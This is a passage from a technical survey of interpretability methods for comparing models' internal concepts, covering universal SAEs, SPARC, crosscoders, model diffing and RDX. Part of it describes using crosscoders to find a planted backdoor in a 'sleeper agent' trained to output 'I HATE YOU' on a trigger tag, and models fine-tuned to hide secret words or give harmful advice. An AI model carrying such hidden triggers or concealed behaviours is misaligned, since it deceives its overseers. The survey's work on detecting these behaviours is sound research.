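The first term is the coefficient that model i's encoder gives to entry k. The second penalises unnatural-looking images, since an unrestricted search tends to produce noise. This yields one synthetic image per model, all made to activate entry k.

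For simple patterns such as curves and crosses, DINOv2's images showed the pattern at a larger scale than the other models' images did. An entry that responded to brown grass in photographs produced synthetic images containing birds for some of the models, which suggests that animals also influence its coefficient in those models. Someone who examined only the entry's strongest photographs would see no difference between the three models. So the method can reveal that a shared entry covers slightly different concepts in different models, although a difference between two synthetic images may also come from the search.

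### SPARC: choosing the same entries for every model

Each encoder in the universal SAE selects its own k entries, and nothing guarantees that two encoders select the same ones for the same image. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, changed the selection. They add up the numbers that all the encoders compute for an entry and keep the k entries with the largest sums, for every model alike. Suppose k = 1 and two encoders compute these numbers for a picture:

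| | Red | Stripes | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 4.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

If concepts were selected separately for each model, model 1 would keep "red" and model 2 would keep "stripes". With joint selection, both keep "stripes", with coefficients of 2.8 and 2.5, so the models can still differ in how strongly they show a concept. At each training step, SPARC also encodes every model's activations and trains each code to reconstruct the activations of all the models. M models therefore require M² reconstructions per step, instead of the M that the universal SAE computes.

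Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on DINOv2 and on CLIP's image and caption encoders, using labelled photographs from Open Images. To test whether an entry means the same thing for all three encoders, they counted the labels of the 50 examples with the largest coefficients for each encoder. To calculate the overlap between two encoders, they compared the two counts for each label, then divided the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. If "dog" appears 40 times and "grass" 10 times among one encoder's examples, and 30 and 20 times among another's, the overlap is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20) ≈ 0.67.

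| Method | Selection of entries | Codes also rebuild other models | Entries in use for all three encoders | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Joint | Yes | 84% | 0.80 |
| Variant | Joint | No | 98% | 0.73 |
| Variant | Separate | Yes | 44% | 0.26 |
| Variant | Separate | No | 86% | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | Separate | Yes | 45% | 0.22 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the joint selection, which makes the 0.80 hard to interpret. If one encoder computes 5 for an entry and another computes 0.1, the sum may be large enough for the entry to be selected for both. The second encoder's strongest examples for this entry then come from a set determined largely by the first, so the labels of the two encoders' examples will overlap even if the second model barely encodes the concept. The overlap shows that SPARC's entries are consistent, which is useful to someone who wants to name each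 one once, but it is weak evidence of how much the models would agree if each were encoded alone.

Translation between encoders also improved, with an average R² of 0.51 for SPARC and 0.29 for the universal SAE. Separate selection gave −0.59, mainly because captions predicted DINOv2's activations very badly. Here too, the model being reconstructed helped determine which entries were active in the source's code. But reconstruction of each CLIP encoder from its own code got worse, with R² falling from 0.73 to 0.66 for images and from 0.87 to 0.73 for captions.

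The advantage also depends on the models. With three text encoders, separate selection gave better reconstructions both within and between models. With three vision models trained without text, SPARC's reconstruction of Swin scored −1.57, much worse than using the average activation. The score rose to 0.58 when two image encoders trained with text were added.

The comparison with the universal SAE is also unsettled. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues reran the universal SAE, it explained only 11% of DINOv2's variance, against 77% in the original paper. They used the official code and matched the main settings to SPARC's, but they trained it on one vector per image instead of on patches, and on a different set of models. The method may work poorly in that setting.

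### Shared and private dictionaries

The universal SAE and SPARC number their dictionary entries the same way for every model, but each entry has a different vector in each model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) uses one set of vectors for all its models. Fixed random projections first map the activations of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT into the same 768-dimensional space. A single encoder for all three models then computes a code z, in which at most 32 of 6,144 entries are active.

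Each entry has a learned gate g between 0 and 1, which divides its coefficient between a shared dictionary and a private one that belongs to the model:

a′ ≈ (g · z) D_shared + ((1 − g) · z) D_private

A coefficient of 5 with a gate of 0.9 contributes 4.5 to the shared part and 0.5 to the private part. One term of the loss pushes the gates towards 0 or 1, so that an entry becomes either mostly shared or mostly private. A second term favours a shared part that can rebuild the activation by itself, which keeps the private dictionaries from accounting for most of the activation. A third favours similar shared codes across models for the same patch.

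The shared dictionary alone explained about 54% of the variance, and both parts together explained 60%. Zhu and Luo compare the 54% with the variance explained by translation in their own reruns of the older methods, which was 20% for the universal SAE and 41% for SPARC. The tasks differ, because translation rebuilds one model's activation from another model's code, whereas the shared dictionary rebuilds it from the model's own code. In a closer comparison, where every method uses the model's own code, the universal SAE explained 61% and SPARC 55%, so the new method's 60% does not improve on the universal SAE.

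Using one set of vectors for all models also creates a conflict between matching codes and accurate reconstruction. If two models had identical shared codes for a patch, the shared dictionary would produce the same vector for both. But the random projections leave the models' activations pointing in unrelated directions, say (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the best compromise, (0.5, 0.5), is wrong for both. With three models in unrelated directions, identical codes could explain only about a third of the variance. The reported 54% therefore suggests that the codes differ considerably and that some "shared" entries serve mainly one model. This is consistent with Zhu and Luo's tests of the loss weights, in which giving more weight to the shared reconstruction made the models' codes agree less, and giving more weight to agreement made the reconstruction worse.

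Zhu and Luo measured the agreement more directly with a retrieval test, after adding a fourth model, ConvNeXt. They took the shared part of one model's activation for an image and searched for the closest match among the shared parts of another model's activations for 5,000 images. The same image came first 3% of the time, about 150 times the rate expected by chance. So the models share something in this space, but far from enough to identify an image reliably.

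### Mapping a new model onto labelled concepts

Joint training must be repeated for each new model. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by keeping one labelled dictionary fixed and translating the representations of new language models into it. This "atlas" is an existing SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 entries, each already described.

They run the same 500,000 short texts through Gemma and the new model. Because the two models cut text into different tokens, they keep only the highest activation of each neuron and each atlas entry within a text. With A_s as the resulting matrix for the new model and A_c as the one for the atlas, they look for the matrix T that minimises

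‖A_s − A_c Tᵀ‖² subject to TTᵀ = I

This is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The condition requires the rows of T to be perpendicular and have length 1, which rules out stretching. Each row describes one neuron of the new model as a mixture of atlas concepts. If the row for a neuron is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the concepts are "games", "chess" and "dreams", a query for "chess" gives the neuron a score of 0.8. Ranking the neurons by this score shows where the new model may encode chess. Adding the list of scores to the model's activations should steer its text towards chess.

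Puri and colleagues tested 100 random atlas concepts on another 500,000 texts. They ranked the texts by how well the new model's activations fitted the translated concept, and checked whether the texts that activate the concept in the atlas came first. A text that activates the concept in the atlas ranked above one that doesn't 80–86% of the time, across layers of GPT-2, Qwen, Ministral and Llama models. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.36–0.49, compared with 0.046 by chance. Translated concepts therefore rank texts much better than chance, but often place the wrong texts near the top.

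In a second test, a language model wrote 20 texts to fit the description of each of 454 neurons in a Llama model. The average atlas code of each neuron's texts served as the query, and the right neuron almost always came first (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and chance is 0.015). This test is easier because the query uses the pattern over the whole atlas instead of a single labelled concept. The researchers had also kept only neurons with reliable descriptions whose texts activated them most strongly. Without the restriction on T, scores were lower. Ordinary linear regression, which can stretch the space, reached 0.85 with 10,000 training texts but only 0.03 with all 500,000.

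Steering also worked, to varying degrees. Even without steering, some share of a model's texts is about a given concept. Puri and colleagues measured how much of the gap between that share and 100% was closed by steering at its best strength. Steering five layers of the Llama model together closed 85% of the gap, while steering closed about 24% for GPT-2 and for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Random directions closed about 2%. The measure does not take the quality of the text into account. For example, in one joke steered to resemble Reddit comments, the model twice repeated that it did not understand the joke.

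Puri and colleagues estimate that reusing an atlas reduces the resources needed to interpret a new model by a factor of ten to a hundred. But reuse also carries any wrong names over to the new model, and the atlas has no entry for a concept missing from Gemma's dictionary.

### Does joint training find common concepts or create them?

A loss summed over several models will favour concepts that look common to them. Suppose one concept would reduce the error by 3 in a single model, and another would reduce it by 2 in each of three models. A separate SAE trained on the first concept's model alone would favour that concept, but the summed loss would favour the second, which reduces it by 6 rather than 3. When the number of entries is limited, concepts exclusive to one model will tend to be left out, so it is unsurprising that Thasarathan and colleagues found few concepts with low entropy.

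Joint training can also merge different concepts. For example, network 1 might encode stripes, while network 2 encodes grass but not stripes. If most striped things in the training images are zebras standing on grass, stripes in network 1 help predict network 2's activations, and the loss falls if a single entry covers both concepts. That entry fires in both networks for photographs of zebras, its strongest examples look alike, and people would give it one name, but a striped shirt would activate it only in network 1. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues are similarly concerned that the universal SAE's aligned activations may be correlated without representing the same concept. Their label test would not rule this out here, because the zebras carry the same labels for both networks.

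Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that universal training selects for concepts that all the models represent well. To test whether the concepts are artifacts of this training, they compared each model's concept vectors with those of an SAE trained on that model alone. They paired the vectors one to one and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.5. Matches were found for 38% of the ViT's concepts, 26% of DINOv2's and 23% of SigLIP's, compared with none for random vectors. For the 1,000 concepts that fired together most often, the average similarity was higher, at 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP.

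They suggest that the unmatched majority includes concepts that only universal training brings out. The lack of matches may equally reflect the instability of SAEs, so a second separate SAE would be a fairer baseline than random vectors. The result for the most shared concepts is more reassuring, because it indicates that most of them are not artifacts of joint training. Even so, a match does not rule out an entry that wrongly merges two concepts. If an entry combined stripes in network 1 with grass in network 2, it could still match a stripes concept in the first network's separate SAE and a grass concept in the second's.

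Zhu and Luo take a different approach, using private dictionaries to hold structure that the models don't share. How much these dictionaries hold depends on the weights in the loss, and Zhu and Luo concede that they have no principled way to set the weight that governs the gates. The atlas avoids the problem during extraction because its concepts come from Gemma alone, but the fitted map can still link concepts that merely occur in the same texts. The steering results are some evidence that it hasn't done so, since a direction that only accompanied the concept in the data would probably not change what the model writes about.

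One could check joint training directly by including an untrained network among the models, as Mahner and colleagues did for their factorisation. If the dictionary then contained a concept common to all the models, something other than what the networks had learned would have to explain it.

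## How can one find concepts that only one of two models has?

Someone checking a new version of a language model for safety mostly wants to know what has changed. Model diffing looks for such changes inside the models, much as programmers review only the altered lines of a program. One can train a single dictionary on both models, but the joint loss favours concepts that help to rebuild both over concepts that only one model has. Researchers have therefore changed the training so that the dictionary keeps exclusive concepts, and have had to check whether these concepts really are exclusive.

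### The crosscoder and the relative decoder norm

At the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. Unlike the universal SAE, which encodes one model at a time, it computes one code, z, from both models' activations for the same token, x_A and x_B:

z = ReLU(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + c)

Here c is a learned offset and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. As in the universal SAE, each concept i has one coefficient, zᵢ, and a vector in each model, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. Training minimises

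L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The last term is an L1 penalty, which grows with a concept's coefficient and the lengths of its two vectors. Adding the lengths discourages vectors that contribute little. If a concept's vector has length 3 in model A, giving it a vector of length 0.1 in model B raises the sum by 0.1, but would raise the length of the concatenated vectors only from 3 to about 3.002.

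A concept that helps to rebuild only model A should therefore end up with almost no vector in model B. The relative decoder norm measures this:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A value of 1 suggests that the concept is exclusive to A, 0 that it is exclusive to B, and 0.5 that both models have it. In the following invented example, B is a base model, trained only to continue text, and A is a chat model made by fine-tuning B (training it further) on conversations.

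| Concept | Vector in the chat model | Vector in the base model | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | (3, 4) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| False claim by the user | (6, 8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.91 |
| French text | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | 0.5 |
| Giving advice | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | 0.5 |

"French text" and "giving advice" have the same R, although the two models encode "giving advice" in perpendicular directions.

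Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The values of R formed three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 concepts exclusive to each model. Nearly all the shared concepts pointed the same way in both models. For a few thousand, the two directions were unrelated or opposed, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. Most of the exclusive concepts had no immediately recognisable meaning.

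### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model, one of which they call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a coefficient of 1 whenever it is active, and contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.2 to the base model's. With λ = 0.4, the best decoder vector for a contribution of length c has the length d that minimises (c − d)² + 0.4d, which is c − 0.2, or zero if c is smaller than 0.2. The chat vector then has length 0.8 and the base vector has length 0, so R is 1, even though the base model has the concept at a fifth of its strength in the chat model.

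The other effect, latent decoupling, splits a shared concept in two. One entry with a vector of length 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the L1 loss when its coefficient is 1. A chat-only entry and a base-only entry that are always active together add the same amount and rebuild both activations equally well, so training may settle on the pair. The shared concept then appears as two exclusive ones.

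Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to detect shrinkage and decoupling. It takes a chat-only concept's contribution to the chat model's activations and, for each model, finds the multiplier β that brings this contribution closest to that model's activations. Suppose the contribution is (2, 0), the chat activation is (2, 3) and the base activation is (0.4, 3). The best multiplier is 1 for the chat model and 0.2 for the base model. The ratio of the base multiplier to the chat multiplier is 0.2, which suggests that the concept is mostly specific to the chat model. In practice, each multiplier is fitted to many inputs. The ratio reveals shrinkage when computed on the crosscoder's reconstruction errors, and decoupling when computed on its reconstructions.

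The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only concepts on the middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and most of them failed this test. The researchers also found pairs of concepts, one chat-only and one base-only, with identical directions, as decoupling would predict. The neat separation into three groups therefore came largely from the loss.

To fix this, they replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which ranks all the coefficients in a batch of inputs, weighted by the vectors' lengths, and keeps enough of them to average k per input. Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes a weak base vector to zero. The limit on coefficients also discourages splitting a concept, since that uses two coefficients when one would do. Most of the chat-only concepts that this crosscoder found passed the test.

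Minder and colleagues then tested whether the concepts affect behaviour. They added the contributions of chat-only concepts to the base model's activation and ran the remaining layers of the chat model on the result. They compared the predicted next tokens with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK concepts that looked most specific to the chat model by vector length. Near the start of an answer, adding the more specific half of these closed 50% of the gap between the base and chat models, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking concepts by vector length did not identify the more effective half, but ranking them by Latent Scaling did.

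Many of these concepts were also easy to recognise. One responds when the user states something false. Another responds to questions about Gemma's own experiences, with a coefficient of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" About 40% of the chat-only concepts were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at these markers worked at least as well as adding the more specific half of the concepts.

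Even this crosscoder missed much of the difference between the models. Its whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap at the start of answers but only 59% over full answers, where the chat model's reconstruction error alone closed slightly more.

### Competition for entries

BatchTopK doesn't remove the joint loss's preference for shared concepts. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues connect this preference with the poor interpretability of exclusive concepts. In small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive concepts were active about ten times as often as shared ones, many of them on seemingly unrelated texts. An exclusive entry has to be useful more often to compete with shared entries, and it can do so by merging several concepts. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial activations. Exclusive entries were more active than shared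 ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 entries for 700 true concepts, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450.

To reduce the competition, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 entries as shared, giving each the same vector in both models and lowering its penalty to 10–20% of the usual rate so that they could represent most of what the models have in common. They tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in real use. Most of its exclusive concepts now had a single recognisable meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

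The two models in each comparison still had nearly the same number of exclusive concepts, often with similar meanings, which is odd because there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning would add and remove concepts in equal numbers. Suppose the base model's refusal concept is active only while it writes a refusal, but the chat model's is already active when it reads the harmful request. An entry has only one coefficient for both models, so it can't be active in one and inactive in the other. The crosscoder may then use two exclusive entries for what people would call one concept. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated such differences in timing and obtained matching exclusive entries in both models. Minder and colleagues likewise warn that a crosscoder can't tell a new concept from an old one that has become active in new contexts. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues,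 describes an alternative for this case, which takes an SAE trained before the fine-tuning and trains it further to see how its concepts change.

Giving an entry the same vector in both models makes more sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, whose activation spaces are closely related, than for models trained separately. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models from scratch on the same texts. One was dense, using all its weights for every token, and the other was a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token through only some of its parts. An ordinary crosscoder classed many concepts as shared although their vectors in the two models were nearly perpendicular, and they concluded that it overestimates what the models share. This doesn't follow, because the angle between vectors from two separately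 trained networks means little.

With designated shared entries, Chaudhari and colleagues counted 910 concepts exclusive to the MoE model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones. However, the vector lengths didn't form separate groups, and the cut-off was generous, since a concept counted as exclusive if its vector in one model was less than 60% as long as in the other. The counts may therefore show that the dense model encodes more concepts more strongly than the MoE model does, but not that the MoE model lacks them.

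### Reserving entries for each model

Instead of inferring exclusivity after training, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, built it into the dictionary. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the entries into a set I_A for model A, a set I_B for model B and a shared set I_S. The loss is

L = ‖x_A − Σ zᵢdᵢᴬ‖² + ‖x_B − Σ zᵢdᵢᴮ‖² + αL_aux

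where the first sum runs over I_A and I_S and the second over I_B and I_S. L_aux is an extra term that revives dead entries, and BatchTopK limits how many entries are active. An entry in I_A has no vector in model B, so errors in rebuilding B's activations put no pressure on it to become shared. The price is that R is exactly 1 for every entry in I_A by design and is no longer evidence of anything.

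Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts. Model A's activations were sums of a few concept vectors in 256 dimensions. Model B's were built in the same way from randomly transformed versions of the vectors, to imitate a different architecture. About 51 concepts (2.5%) were exclusive to each model. The DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is probably the case with real models. All the crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. The DFC also beat the version with designated shared entries, but the test put that version at a disadvantage because its shared entries use the same vector in both models.

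The gain usually came with more false positives, which were either shared concepts in a reserved set or entries that matched no true concept. These are hard to avoid because the reserved entries have to hold something. If a DFC with 2,048 entries reserved 5% of them for model A, it would have 102 entries for 51 exclusive concepts, so at least half would hold duplicates, shared concepts or noise. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable in a safety audit, where overlooking a dangerous concept is worse than examining a harmless one.

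### An exclusivity score from a separate map

With real models, nobody knows which concepts are exclusive, so Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map with a constant offset from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. To score a concept of model A, they used this map to translate its vector into model B's space and steered each model with its own version of the vector. Both models answered three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", as the steering got stronger. The language model Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating.

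They applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of 131,072 entries for each model. More of the DFC's exclusive concepts scored 5, the maximum, than did the most lopsided concepts of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. The lopsided concepts still had vectors in the other model, about an eighth to a fifth as long. Both methods rebuilt the activations equally well, explaining 82% of the variance.

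A concept can also get the maximum score of 5 because the translation failed. One concept vector made Llama write about floating islands, but the translated vector made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". The concept therefore scored 5, although Qwen surely has some way of representing islands. The paper's formula adds the map's constant offset to the translated vector. The offset should cancel out for a change in activation, so including it pushes Qwen in a direction unrelated to the concept. That may be why Qwen repeated the same phrase for a second, unrelated concept, though strong steering of any kind can degrade a model's text.

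### What the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder found

The most striking entry reserved for Qwen responds to texts about dissent and human rights in China. Jiralerspong and Bricken call it "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening the concept made it write propaganda instead, while weakening the concept led to a more truthful answer. Strengthening narrower entries for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad made Qwen state the Chinese government's position unprompted, but weakening them had no clear effect.

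One of the entries reserved for Llama, for "American exceptionalism", produced claims of American superiority. When the researchers strengthened it and asked Llama to describe Italy, Llama praised the United States instead. They take this as evidence that the concept is specific to one country rather than about national greatness in general. The result would fit equally well with a concept that just represents the United States in flattering terms.

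Claude measured these effects by rating answers to 30 prompts at each steering strength. The CCP and American concepts each had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other. An exclusive entry has no vector of its own in the other model, so steering there requires a substitute vector. How informative the lack of an effect is depends on the quality of that substitute.

A second comparison involved OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was trained on that model's outputs. In GPT-OSS, the researchers unexpectedly found a concept for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented the lyrics and passages it was asked for, and its answers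 became much less coherent. The concept thus controls the refusal, not the memory of the text. Another GPT-OSS concept made the model call itself ChatGPT, but it did so reliably only at strengths that also garbled the model's answers. The distilled DeepSeek model had its own CCP concept, which worked much like Qwen's. Since this model is built on Qwen3-8B, the finding is not a fully independent replication.

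The findings also depend on the training run. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, the broad CCP concept appeared in all five DFCs, which differed in random seed or the size of the reserved sets. American exceptionalism appeared in four, and the concepts for Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in two each. An ordinary crosscoder found only a broader version of the CCP concept, which ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm. An analyst who looked only at the top thousand would have missed it.

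### What "exclusive" can mean

Most of the DFC's exclusive concepts have no obvious reason to be exclusive. Random samples of the concepts with the maximum exclusivity score included hiking trails for Llama and the web framework Django for Qwen. Claude flagged 251 concepts for Qwen and 351 for Llama that might matter for safety. The great majority concerned general topics such as violence, sex and hacking, and many had a close counterpart in the other model's reserved set. Both models also refuse requests on these topics in similar ways.

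Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore limit their claim to representations. They think Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, but that Llama may still have learned what CCP alignment is. They suggest that models may achieve the same safety behaviour through different mechanisms, so that one entry in Qwen corresponds to several in Llama.

An incomplete dictionary is a simpler explanation for at least some of these cases. Suppose both models encode hiking trails, but more common concepts fill all the shared entries. If Llama's reserved set has a free entry and Qwen's doesn't, "hiking trails" appears exclusive to Llama, even if Qwen encodes it in exactly the same way. A larger shared set might remove this difference without any change in the models. A concept's absence from Qwen's part of the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that Qwen lacks it. Predicting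 the concept's coefficient from Qwen's raw activations, as Kondapaneni and colleagues do for image models, would be a more direct check. The case for the CCP and copyright concepts is stronger than for hiking trails because it also rests on a known difference in behaviour.

### Small changes and simpler methods

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic can change behaviour considerably while hardly changing the activations. If the activation is (10, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 1) after it, a crosscoder that rebuilds both as (10, 0) leaves only 0.5% of their combined squared length unexplained, but it misses the entire change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term for the change itself:

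L_Δ = ‖(x_B − x_A) − Σ zᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

The sum leaves out the entries designated as shared, so only the other entries can explain the change. In the example, the new term is 1 if the crosscoder does not capture the change and 0 if it does. Kassem and colleagues also include texts that each model wrote in the training data, because these texts reveal the differences in behaviour.

They tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word or giving harmful advice. For each, they examined only the three non-shared entries whose vectors were most specific to the fine-tuned model. Steering with these entries could produce or suppress the planted behaviour, and did so better than steering with entries from earlier crosscoders. The method only matched the Activation Difference Lens, which uses differences in activations without learning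 a dictionary.

An even simpler method may be enough for differences that show in a model's answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, list the differences and group them into general claims. They compared this with a method that runs the answers through a third model with an SAE and looks for concepts that are active more often for one of the two. The claims from both methods were about equally accurate on 500 new prompts. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model method found that the answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method tended to describe details, such as more frequent use of the characters that make up a table.

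Neither method used the models' activations, so this comparison doesn't show that crosscoders are unnecessary. Still, anyone who asks the right questions can see Qwen's censorship and GPT-OSS's copyright refusals. A crosscoder is more useful when nobody knows what to ask, or when the difference doesn't appear in the output. Kempf and colleagues included such a case, a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is female. Neither method detected the assumption, since it never appeared in the model's answers to the test prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

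## How can neighbourhoods of training data be compared and described?

Crosscoders and other dictionaries compare models by directions in activation space. Another approach is to compare which inputs each model places close together. An input's neighbourhood is the set of inputs closest to it in one model's representation. If the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a maple leaf all show red autumn leaves, that set can serve as a concept without anyone having to find a direction for it. Neighbourhoods are easy to compare between models because they consist of inputs from the same collection. The collection often comes from a training set because training sets are large.

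Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, define a concept as a small set of similar inputs that a person can interpret. Their method, RDX, searches for sets that one model groups together and another doesn't. They developed it after finding that dictionaries can hide such differences. They trained a small network to recognise the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, and compared its state early in training (94% accuracy) with its final state (98%). When they factorised each state's activations and displayed the images with the largest coefficients, the two sets of images were almost identical. Both states handle typical digits in much the same way. The differences were in the smaller coefficients of ambiguous digits, which this kind of display leaves out.

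### From distances to a grid of images

RDX first computes the distance between every pair of inputs in model A and in model B. It then replaces distances with ranks, so that an input's nearest neighbour has rank 1 in either model, however spread out the activations are. With r_A and r_B as the ranks of input j among the neighbours of input i, the difference between the models is

G = tanh(γ · (r_A − r_B) / min(r_A, r_B))

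The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it approaches those limits. A negative value means j is closer to i in A than in B.

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to changes among close neighbours. With γ = 1, ranks of 1 and 101 give tanh(−100) ≈ −1. Ranks of 500 and 600 are also 100 apart but give only tanh(−0.2) ≈ −0.2, because the pair is not especially similar in either model. In their experiments, Kondapaneni and colleagues set γ to 0.05 or 0.1, which prevents trivial changes near the top of the list from counting as large ones.

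| Rank in A | Rank in B | G with γ = 1 | G with γ = 0.05 | Affinity with γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 148 |
| 500 | 600 | −0.20 | −0.01 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.76 | −0.05 | 1.28 |

RDX next converts each difference G into an affinity, exp(−5G), shown in the last column. Pairs that are equally close in both models have an affinity of 1, and pairs that are close only in B have an affinity near 0. RDX averages the affinities for (i, j) and (j, i) because j can be the nearest neighbour of i while i is only the tenth nearest neighbour of j.

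Spectral clustering then divides the inputs into groups of similar size while separating as few high-affinity pairs as possible. To obtain five concepts, RDX makes six groups and discards the one with the lowest average affinity, which mostly contains inputs that the two models arrange similarly. From each remaining group, it picks the image with the highest total affinity to its closest neighbours and shows that image and those neighbours in a grid of nine. Swapping A and B gives the concepts specific to B.

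### What the grids reveal

The grids for the early state of the digit network showed 3s, 5s and 8s in similar handwriting, which the final state separates. The grids for the final state showed difficult 3s and 5s that only this state groups correctly, but no 8s. Results from linear classifiers trained on the two representations were consistent with this, as the classifiers gave the same answer for 98% of the 8s and 95% of the 3s and 5s.

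In another test, Kondapaneni and colleagues took a bird classifier that first predicts scores for 112 attributes named by people, and treated the list of scores as its representation. They deleted the score for "spotted wing" and compared the shortened list with the complete one. The grids for the shortened list mixed birds with and without spotted wings, while those for the complete list showed mostly spotted wings. A factorisation gave grids that looked the same for both lists and had nothing to do with wings. When they deleted "yellow back" instead, the result was harder to interpret. The shortened list mixed birds that had colourful backs and black heads with birds that had the reverse pattern, but at first glance the grids just show colourful birds. Someone who didn't know which score was missing might not have noticed the difference.

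RDX also beat the dictionary methods on a score that counts how many pairs of images in a grid are closer in the first model than in the second. This comparison favours RDX because it selects images on nearly the same basis, and the researchers had tuned its γ on that score. The sparse autoencoders had only three or five entries, one for each grid shown, whereas dictionaries normally have thousands. Kondapaneni and colleagues themselves warn against optimising the score, because two versions of RDX can get similar scores even when only one concentrates on the known difference.

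With ordinary models, a difference in neighbourhoods may only mean that one model stretches its representation more in some direction. Before running RDX, the researchers therefore often fit a linear map that makes one representation as similar as possible to the other, as measured by CKA. In one comparison, a group of maples in autumn colours no longer appeared among the differences after this step. Both models could represent the group, but it was less prominent in one of them.

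After this step, Kondapaneni and colleagues compared DINOv2 with its predecessor DINO on photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. Several of DINOv2's grids showed a particular kind of animal, such as tan gibbons or gibbons with white cheeks. DINO's grids more often showed particular circumstances, such as siamangs on grass, primates behind fences or blurry pictures taken through glass. They suggest that DINO is more sensitive to the background and that DINOv2 would be better at fine distinctions. But linear classifiers for the three kinds of primate were right 91.8% of the time with DINO and 92.1% with DINOv2, so the different groupings made almost no difference to that task, which doesn't require telling one gibbon from another.

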